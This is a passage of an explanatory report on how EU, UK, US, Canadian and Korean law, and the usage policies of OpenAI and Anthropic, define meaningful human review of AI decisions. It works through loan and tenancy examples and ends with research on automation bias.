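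These standards carry a presumption of compliance but come from private organisations, so it matters who writes them and whether outsiders can follow the work. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the Commission's role. The Ombudsman asked, among other things, who belonged to the group preparing the standards, which transparency rules applied and how the Commission monitored the process. Before the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, it must check that the standard meets the legal requirements it is supposed to cover.

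The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration by the Commission, according to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, wanted the Commission to do more to make the process transparent to the public. This matters for human oversight because the amount of evidence a provider needs before it can call its system overseeable affects the protection of rights, and the companies that would have to pay for that evidence have an interest in how much is required.

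The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which include the duties on instructions and oversight. The 2026 amendment extended the guidelines to the deployer's duties in Article 26 and requires the Commission to pay particular attention to the needs of smaller companies and local public authorities. The amendment sets a date for guidance on how the Act fits with product safety laws, but none for these guidelines, and the Commission seems not to have published them by early December 2026. National authorities will probably rely on them, and the amendment requires governments to take them into account when setting rules on penalties. The guidelines could usefully include an example of an overseer who has too little time to do the job.

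### Fines

Article 99 leaves the rules on penalties to national governments, within limits. The maximum fine for breaching most of the duties described here is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as the compliance vendor Tech Jack Solutions notes, or €15 million if that is more. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for appointing overseers who lack the necessary training.

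For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown that category. If the software company has 600 employees and a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine has fallen from €15 million to €3 million. Such a company may sell its system to hundreds of employers, so the number of applicants it can harm depends little on its size.

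Under Article 99, this maximum applies to breaches of the provider's duties and of deployers' duties under Article 26. It does not cover the duties on AI literacy or the fundamental rights impact assessment, for which national law sets the penalties. Each country also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital might not be fined for breaking the same rule as the supermarket.

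If the lab that made the language model also sells the recruitment system, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises the lab. The Office can fine the lab up to the same maximum for breaching any provision of the Act that applies to it, including provisions missing from the list. The supermarket would still answer to its national authority.

The overseer is neither a provider nor a deployer, and the Act does not fine her for missing an error. It also doesn't protect her if her employer blames her for one, a situation Madeleine Elish described as a moral crumple zone.

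## The rights of the person the decision is about

The AI Act mostly places duties on providers and deployers and gives few rights to the people their systems assess. Those people rely mainly on the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, which are those made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation.

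Suppose Marta, a care worker, applies on her bank's website for €8,000 to replace her car. A machine-learning model that the bank trained on past loans estimates a 9% chance that she will fail to repay. The bank's limit is 7%, so it refuses her application within a minute. Her rights under the two laws depend on whether anyone at the bank considered her application and, if so, how much that person contributed to the decision.

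### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. A legal effect changes a person's rights or status, as when an agency refuses housing benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, so Marta's case qualifies. In their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), known as WP251, the EU's data protection regulators added decisions about access to health services and university admission. They thought most targeted advertising doesn't have such an effect, but regularly showing high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty might.

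The article is worded as a right, but the regulators treat it as a ban with exceptions, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2023. A company therefore breaks the law if it makes such a decision when no exception applies, even if nobody objects.

A company may still leave the decision to software in three cases: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Marta's bank would probably like to rely on the contract, but the regulators read "necessary" narrowly. The contract exception fails if a less intrusive method would work as well, and banks lent money for a long time without software. The regulators accept, however, that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. Consent is also uncertain, because it counts only if Marta is free to refuse.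 The bank would probably have to offer her an assessment by a person as an alternative.

If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, Marta can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. According to WP251, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must assess all the relevant data, including anything she adds. If the bank's records still show a debt that she paid off in March, she can point this out, though the reviewer may still refuse the loan.

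Article 22 does not guarantee these safeguards when a law authorises the automated decision. That law must protect people's rights, but lawmakers can choose how. If a computer refuses someone's benefit claim, that person may therefore have weaker rights than Marta has against her bank, depending on the country they live in.

### The employee who only confirms

Suppose the bank tries to avoid Article 22 by having an employee, Tom, confirm every refusal. He gets 450 a day, or about one a minute, and sees only the applicant's name and score. On a literal reading, Tom's confirmation means the decision is no longer "solely" automated, so Marta loses her rights.

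Tom is in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, but WP251 requires more than his presence. It warns companies against "fabricating human involvement" and treats a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies the software's results without really influencing them.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023, in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had dismissed drivers after its software detected signs of fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court considered the staff's role little more than symbolic, so it treated the dismissals as solely automated. It also ordered Ola to disclose information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles that affected which drivers got work. Later that year, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because it had still not given two drivers a proper explanation.

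After these rulings, a bank that wants to rely on Tom needs evidence of what he read and how he reached his view. A record showing that he rarely changes the result would not be conclusive, because the model might nearly always be right. But a bank that gives him a minute per case and no file would have little other evidence to offer.

### When the score is itself the decision

Many lenders buy their scores from a credit agency, the largest of which in Germany is SCHUFA. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score, she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

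If the court had accepted this, she would have had no way to get the score explained, because the lender that made the decision could not explain it and SCHUFA, which could, had supposedly decided nothing. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

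The ruling makes a token human reviewer even less useful. A lender can employ a thoughtful loan officer, but if she rejects nearly everyone with a low score, the agency has already made the decision that matters. The agency then needs its own exception, which may be hard to find because it usually has no contract with the applicant.

The Court did not say how strong the influence has to be. A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed score is an easy case. The answer is less clear if the score is one of ten factors and changes the result for a third of applicants. The reasoning could also apply beyond credit. The supermarket's software left 3,800 people off the shortlist and no recruiter considered them, so they have a good argument that the ranking was the decision in their case.

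### What the bank has to explain

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for their personal data. If the organisation has made a solely automated decision about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22. The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

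The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use them. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the bank could tell Marta that her risk would have been below 7% if she had earned €250 more a month or had not been overdrawn in June.

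She can check a statement like that against her payslips. But when a model uses hundreds of variables, the bank can choose from many such statements, and it will probably pick one that is easy to defend. For example, it may mention her overdraft but not her postcode.

Companies can no longer refuse access to information simply by claiming that it is a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides in each case. Austrian law had generally excluded access to trade secrets, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

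Regulators have begun to punish poor explanations. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit ratings, and when they asked why, the company did not give them adequate reasons.

### What Article 86 adds

If a loan officer really weighs Marta's score against other evidence, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many such decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person believes harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the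 decision.

So the bank would have to tell Marta that its model rated her a high risk, that the loan officer also looked at her savings and her employment contract, and which of these counted most. It would not have to reconsider the loan, listen to her reply or let her speak to the officer.

The right also does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, as the GDPR does for solely automated decisions. Annex III's entry on creditworthiness excludes AI that detects financial fraud, so if the bank's fraud detector blocked Marta's application before the credit model ran, she might get no explanation under Article 86. The article sets no deadline, whereas a company normally has one month to answer a request under the GDPR. A company that breaches the GDPR's rules on individual rights can be fined up to €20 million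 or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act does not specify a maximum fine for a breach of Article 86, so national law has to set one.

Marta may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The chapter containing it began to apply in August 2026, but the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the delayed rules for Annex III apply only from December 2027. The bank could argue that no credit model counts as high-risk before then. It could also argue that its model is exempt after that date because it is an older system whose design has not changed significantly.

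### The refused loan under both laws

The table assumes that Article 86 applies and that the bank relies on Marta's contract or consent for any solely automated decision.

| What Marta can demand | Software decides, or Tom only confirms | A loan officer really decides |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of her data and the correction of errors (GDPR) | Yes | Yes |
| An explanation of how the model used her data (GDPR, Article 15) | Yes | Not guaranteed |
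| An explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Only where the GDPR does not already provide it | Yes |
| Human intervention, a chance to give her view and to contest the refusal (GDPR, Article 22) | Yes | No |
| The loan | No | No |

Marta loses her right to contest the refusal because the loan officer was involved. This is reasonable if the officer did the job properly, since a person has already considered her case. But Marta cannot see how carefully the officer worked, and the bank has a strong incentive to overstate the officer's role. She may need a regulator or a court to determine whether the officer did enough for her to lose that right.

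The EU's revised consumer credit directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, gives borrowers further rights through national rules that were due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for an explanation, give her view and request a review by a person, even if the processing was only part of the assessment. This largely fills the gap in the right-hand column for an ordinary consumer loan like Marta's, but the directive does not cover the supermarket's job applicants.

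### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. The AI Act part is already law, but negotiations on the data protection part continue (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

The Commission's version would replace the opening right with a rule that a company may make a significant decision solely by automated means only if one of the three exceptions applies. It would also widen the contract exception so that it could apply even where a person could have made the decision. Marta's bank could then argue that an automated credit check was necessary for the loan, even though the bank employs loan officers.

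The Commission's main argument is legal certainty. If an automated decision counts as necessary only when no human could make it, almost nothing qualifies, because people can assess loans, insurance claims and job applications, though more slowly. A lender that promises an answer in a minute cannot know whether a court will consider its software necessary. Applicants would also keep the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

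The new opening words keep the general ban on automated decisions, since a rule that allows something "only where" a condition holds still forbids it everywhere else. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, therefore overstates their effect when it objects that the Commission wants to abandon the ban. The contract exception is the larger change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warns that companies could justify automated decisions more easily whenever a contract is involved. That criticism seems right, and the draft preamble does little to limit the effect. Under it, companies should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but they need not compare those methods with a decision by a loan officer.

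*Tech & Rights*, a page by the European civil liberties group Liberties, cites the Dutch welfare scandal as a warning about automated decisions. The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal was serious, but it is a poor example for this change because a benefits agency usually acts under a law, not under a contract with the claimant.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has been more cautious than the Commission. Its first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (20 February 2026), dropped the change to Article 22, which EDRi welcomed. The change returned in a weaker form in April. Under the second draft, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the article would keep the right, the ban and the three exceptions much as they are. Only the preamble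 would state that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it cannot override the articles, so Marta would have a better chance of challenging her bank under this version than under the Commission's.

The fourth draft did not change this part, according to the Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The note also records that many governments complained that there was no impact assessment. Without one, nobody had worked out how many more decisions companies would hand over to software.

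On 21 October the governments agreed on a negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, though their known objections concern other parts of the package, such as trade secrets and cookies. The European Parliament had no position by late October. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until Parliament agrees on a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. The present Article 22 applies until the two sides settle on a text.

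### A change to the right of access

The package's change to the right of access could affect Marta more than the new Article 22, because she needs that right to get her explanation. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse a request, or charge for it, if someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Companies would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the request was excessive. The Commission mainly had in mind people who make requests to extract compensation, but a bank could read the words more broadly and apply them to Marta, whose purpose is to get a loan.

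In its May draft, the Council of the EU (2026) required the company to demonstrate an abusive intention. A month later it asked governments whether they would prefer "reasonable grounds" after all, although it warned in its own note that a lower burden of proof would affect people's rights and lead to more disputes. Cornelißen writes that the October position makes it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, but that the Council's press release does not specify how much easier.

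EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive just because it is broad or exploratory. This would help people like Marta, who cannot ask a precise question about a model she has never seen. It would also help workers such as the Uber and Ola drivers, who used access requests to build their case. The Amsterdam court rejected the companies' claim that this was an abuse. *Digitaler Omnibus*, an overview on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that a November 2026 study by the European Trade Union Institute found that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

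### Rights that people have to claim

Marta has to know that software assessed her, find the right office, write to it, understand the answer and argue with it. Deployers' duty to notify people helps only with the first step. Many people lack the means or the confidence to take the other steps, so Huq and Green's objection to appeals applies here too.

Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 200 people. If one in ten asks for a review and the reviewer corrects 80% of those cases, 16 people get their loan and 184 do not. Correcting every reviewed case would help only four more people, while doubling the number who ask would help another 16. Article 22 does not expressly require the bank to reopen the other refusals once it has found the fault.

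The ban itself does not depend on Marta in this way, because a regulator can act against a bank that had no valid exception even if no customer has complained. But regulators often learn of problems from complaints, and the cases that shaped Article 22 all began with a person who persisted. The Austrian customer went as far as the EU's highest court over a €10 phone contract. The drivers had support from a union and a specialist organisation, and few borrowers have either kind of support.

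A right to contest a decision also does little to help even a capable claimant if the person or court hearing the complaint applies the same bad rule. In the Dutch benefits scandal, many parents appealed, but for years the courts upheld the tax office's harsh reading of the law.

The GDPR partly remedies this by letting Marta authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on her behalf. Each country may also let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. This second option suits people who would never complain themselves, because an organisation could challenge the bank's model for all 200 of them at once.

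On this view, the dispute over the contract exception is about what happens to applicants who don't ask for a human. If the bank must have a person assess the loan before refusing it, Marta gets that assessment whether or not she knows her rights. If the bank may refuse her by software and offer a human on request, only those who ask are protected. The Commission's change would therefore take little protection from a confident applicant with access to legal advice, and more from the 180 people in the example who never wrote to the bank.

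## What counts as human review in other laws and in AI companies' terms

EU regulators and courts have decided case by case when a reviewer does too little for the review to count. Lawmakers elsewhere and companies that sell AI models have started to put the test in writing. They describe a real review in fairly similar ways, but they differ much more on what an organisation owes the applicant if the review was a formality.

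Suppose Priya applies to rent a flat through a letting agency. An AI system reads her payslips, bank statements and references, recommends that the agency refuse her, and drafts the refusal letter. Dan, who works there, can read her file and decide for himself, or he can send the letter without reading the file. Annex III of the EU's AI Act does not list private tenancies, but several rules elsewhere explicitly mention housing.

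### When a real review takes the decision outside the rules

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 in its own version. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Special rules apply if such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, as refusing them a home probably does.

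The new rules apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation can now usually let software decide, as long as the organisation informs the person, hears her side, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. Automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, are still generally prohibited. This could matter to Priya if her bank statements show a disability benefit.

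The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained what makes human involvement "meaningful" in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Designing the system does not count, because the designers finish their work before there is an actual decision to influence. An agency therefore can't rely on what Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement, however carefully it set the system's limits. The reviewer must also be able to change the outcome before it takes effect, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

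The law firm Edwin Coe's note *AI and recruitment* expected the final guidance later in 2026 and a statutory code of practice after that. Organisations seem to need such guidance, because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

If Dan only presses "send", the refusal is solely automated and the agency owes Priya the safeguards. Letting software decide does not necessarily break the law, but counting Dan as a reviewer and offering her no safeguards does. If he reads the file properly, she loses the safeguards. LOTI, which supports technology projects in London's councils, points out in *Humans in the lead* (2026) that human review has two roles in UK law. It determines whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must also carry it out to comply with data protection law. LOTI wants the review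 to be "timely, meaningful, and competent" in both roles.

California takes a similar approach in regulations that businesses must follow from January 2027. The National Law Review reports that they cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

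An earlier draft of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) rules also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, which would have included many tools that only advise. The agency narrowed the definition before adopting the rules. As the National Law Review notes, a business with enough human involvement can now use the same tools and avoid the "burdensome compliance activities".

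If Dan fails the test, the agency must tell Priya about the technology in advance, explain on request how it used the output, and let her opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if she can appeal to a person who has the authority to change the decision. None of these duties apply if Dan passes. The conditions set no minimum time, but an agency whose records show he spent ten seconds per file would struggle to argue that he analysed anything.

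The agency itself decides whether Dan meets the standard for human review. If it decides that he does, Priya gets no notice, so she may never learn that there was a review to question. The rules also cover only larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, so they don't apply to a landlord with two flats.

### Colorado's review on request

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk assessment programmes, and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado hits reset on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless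 a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

Careful human review does not exempt a decision from Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers any system that "materially influences" a decision about a job, a loan, a university place, a home or one of several other listed matters. A system does this if its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending a result. The agency therefore has less to gain from exaggerating Dan's role in Colorado than in California.

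The law excludes tools used solely to summarise, translate or draft material for human review. If Dan had decided to refuse Priya and then asked the AI to word the letter, the agency would have no duties to her under this law. A system that recommends refusals would be hard to defend as a drafting tool, though an agency might be tempted to describe every system that way.

Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is the most detailed of these. The reviewer needs training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". She also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its main limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors that produced the output.

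The requirement to look at primary evidence is the most useful part. If the AI has mistaken Priya's weekly pay for her monthly pay, its summary will make it look as if she can't afford the flat. A reviewer could read that summary carefully and find nothing wrong with it, but would see the mistake by checking her payslip.

But Priya gets this review only if she asks for it after the refusal, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The agency has 30 days to explain the AI's role to her, and by then it may well have let the flat to someone else. The law still entitles her to have the wrong pay figure corrected, but not a score or prediction. Correcting the figure could help with her next application if the agency keeps her file.

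She also can't sue under the new law if the review is a formality, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. For the first budget year, the legislature set aside $46,190, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. That won't pay for many investigations into whether reviewers open their files. The attorney general must also adopt rules on disclosure and review by 1 January 2027, and the National Law Review warns that companies may see the final version only shortly before they have to comply.

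### Canada and South Korea

Canada's federal government bases its requirements for human involvement on the stakes of the decision, much as the European Commission proposed in 2020, but Canada also has a procedure for measuring those stakes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

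The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, which a department must answer before it puts a system into use. The score places the system at one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. Systems at levels 1 and 2 may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. Under the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, outside experts or other qualified reviewers must also examine any system at level 2 or above.

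A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets a 15% reduction in the system's risk score. A system with 55% of the maximum score would otherwise be at level 3, but the reduction takes it below 50% and into level 2, where software may decide alone. The reduction makes sense if the precautions make the system safer, but the points come from the department's own answers.

The directive specifies who must decide more clearly than how they must do it. An officer who signs whatever the system recommends has still formally made the final decision, and the directive has no real equivalent to Colorado's detailed conditions. A department that breaches the directive faces no fine. The law firm Osler's guide, *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, notes that the Treasury Board can take measures against the department and that the people affected must have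 a way to challenge the decision.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its rules on "high-impact" AI cover systems in listed fields that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The list includes hiring and loan screening but does not name private tenancies. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators must provide a way for people to supervise the system and intervene, explain the main criteria behind its results, and document their safety measures.

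A mechanism for intervention is closer to oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act than to a review of Priya's case, because the maker of the screening software could provide one even if nobody ever opened her file. The duty also falls mainly on companies that develop AI or offer products based on it, so it would probably apply to the maker but not to the letting agency. If the mechanism exists only on paper, the science ministry can order the company to correct this and fine it up to 30 million won, about $20,000, for ignoring the order. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

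### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

AI companies set their own conditions, which apply even where no law covers human review. If the letting agency's software runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the agency has to follow that company's usage policy as well as the law.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force in their current form since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". They list twelve such areas, including "housing", "education", "employment" and "migration". A copy from November 2025 referred to high-stakes "decisions" instead. "Actions" also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone. This matters because AI agents can now file an eviction form without anyone having clearly decided to evict.

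The rule applies to everyone who uses OpenAI's services, but it does not define human review or require the reviewer to have any particular training, evidence or authority. The agency could therefore argue that Dan's click is enough. OpenAI's *Business terms* are no stricter, since they make customers responsible for checking outputs, "utilizing human review as appropriate".

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, a "qualified person must meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate outputs in that field, and a licence if the law requires one. The user must also tell the person affected that AI helped produce the decision. The policy lists eleven high-risk areas, including housing, which covers "approving, denying,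 or ranking a rental or purchase application".

Anyone who uses Anthropic's products for such a recommendation must meet these requirements. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* had limited the previous version's requirements to outputs that consumers see, so a letting agency could have argued that a recommendation shown only to its own staff was exempt.

Some decisions in a person's favour do not need a reviewer, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but this exception does not cover a reduced benefit. Like the Commission's benefits example from 2020, it saves human attention for the people who stand to lose. Tenancies are not among the exceptions, and a landlord who accepts one applicant usually turns down the others.

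Another exemption waives review if the model applies "a fixed rule, formula, or algorithm" and exercises no judgement about the individual, presumably because such a rule leaves the model little room for error. This exemption is harder to defend because the rule itself may be wrong, as Robodebt's was.

Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic used to act only on violations of its policy that it had learned of, but may now act when it suspects one. It can warn a customer, or restrict or end the customer's access. OpenAI also threatens loss of access and lets customers appeal.

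Neither company appears to have published figures on customers it has penalised for skipping human review. The misuse described in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) concerns influence operations, weapons and surveillance. An AI company can see that a customer is asking its model to assess tenants, but it usually can't see whether an employee opened the file afterwards. Priya can't do much to help the company find out, because the agency has to tell her that it used AI but doesn't have to say whose. For now, the terms mainly give careful customers a reason to set up a review and let the AI company stop serving a careless customer after a scandal.

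The terms can also affect how the law applies, as in the EU. Colorado's act exempts some chatbots that inform consumers if nobody markets them for decisions like Priya's and an acceptable use policy prohibits using their output for such decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic allow this use with human review, so their policies alone probably don't meet the second condition.

### One refused tenancy under each rule

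The table covers a case in which the AI recommended the refusal as well as drafting the letter, the agency is large enough for California's regulations to apply, and the rules due in January 2027 have taken effect.

| Rule | Dan only presses "send" | Dan reads the file and decides |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The agency must inform Priya, hear her side, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the refusal | These safeguards do not apply |
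| California | The agency owes her notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out or a human appeal | These duties do not apply |
| Colorado | The agency owes her notice, an explanation within 30 days, and a review on request if commercially reasonable | The same, if the recommendation influenced him |
| Canada | The directive does not bind a private agency | The same |
| South Korea | The software's supplier must provide for human intervention, if tenant screening counts as high-impact | The same |
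| OpenAI | Arguably a breach, since "human review" has no definition | Allowed |
| Anthropic | A breach, for which the agency could lose access | Allowed if Dan is qualified and the agency tells Priya that it used AI |

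## How well people catch AI errors

The stricter rules on human review depend on Dan noticing the AI's mistake if he has the payslip, the training and the authority to change the result. The evidence that people do notice is mixed. EDPS (2025) warns that a person's presence alone will probably not stop a system from harming people. In one experiment, doctors caught two thirds of an AI system's errors. In another, even very experienced doctors got fewer than half the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

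### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and omission. A recruiter makes an error of commission if she rejects an applicant because the software gave them a low score, even though the CV in front of her meets every requirement. She makes an error of omission if she misses a forged diploma because the software didn't flag it.

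People also reject good advice, which researchers call disuse or algorithm aversion. False alarms often cause it, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its summary of research on automation. A fraud investigator who has cleared thirty honest claimants flagged by the system may not look hard at the thirty-first, even if that claimant is guilty.

People can accept AI advice when it is wrong or reject it when it is right, and reducing one of these errors can increase the other. If a manager tells her staff that the software is often wrong, they will probably overrule more of its mistakes but also more of its correct answers. Evaluating human oversight therefore requires knowing how often the advice is wrong and how people respond to both wrong and correct advice.

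### Averages over hundreds of experiments

The largest summary of the evidence is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. On average, people did 0.53 standard deviations better with the AI than without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people working alone.

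But only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. In those experiments, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The same researchers had already found this pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). They combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found a loss of 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as many rules on human review require.

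The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54 compared with leaving the AI alone. One team whose work the review cites used the same design for several tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time in both of these:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
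|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves over the AI. For example, someone who knows birds can see that the AI has confused two species of gull, while someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no such basis for overruling it. These results fit the contradiction Green saw in asking people to check a system that predicts better than they do.

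The 2026 analysis draws on an almost entirely different set of studies, so it shows that the problem has outlasted the older systems. It doesn't show that the problem has grown, because the margins of error of the two estimates overlap. It found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which only three of the earlier experiments had tested. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. These comparisons are exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

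The new analysis has some weaknesses. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably leaves out the newest models. AI agents extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Averages like these also count every case equally. Suppose a reviewer wrongly overrules the AI on ten parking permit applications and rightly stops one eviction. She lowers the average score, but most people would still want her to review decisions.

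### Doctors who get wrong advice

Medical experiments are useful here because there is usually a right answer, and researchers can plant a wrong one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, gave 44 physicians six fictitious cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, probably far more than most overseers will get. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group, chosen at random, got suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors, and scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group.

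So the training did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice. However, the difference between the groups probably overstates automation bias, because the trial compared bad advice with error-free advice and had no group without AI. Even a physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would have had less help than a colleague who received the right answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that gives better evidence of this bias, because both groups received the same partly wrong advice. Physicians who also saw cues about how far to trust each answer scored 7.6 percentage points higher, so those without the cues must have missed errors that they were able to catch.

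Another approach is to record what people think before they see the AI's answer. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* did this with people reading X-ray images. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after feedback from an AI that was right, and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). If these effects stayed the same, the AI would have to be right only about a quarter of the time to raise the whole group's accuracy, and a little over 40% of the time to raise the students'. People would presumably stop listening to an AI that was wrong so often, but the figures show that an AI can regularly mislead people and still improve their accuracy overall.

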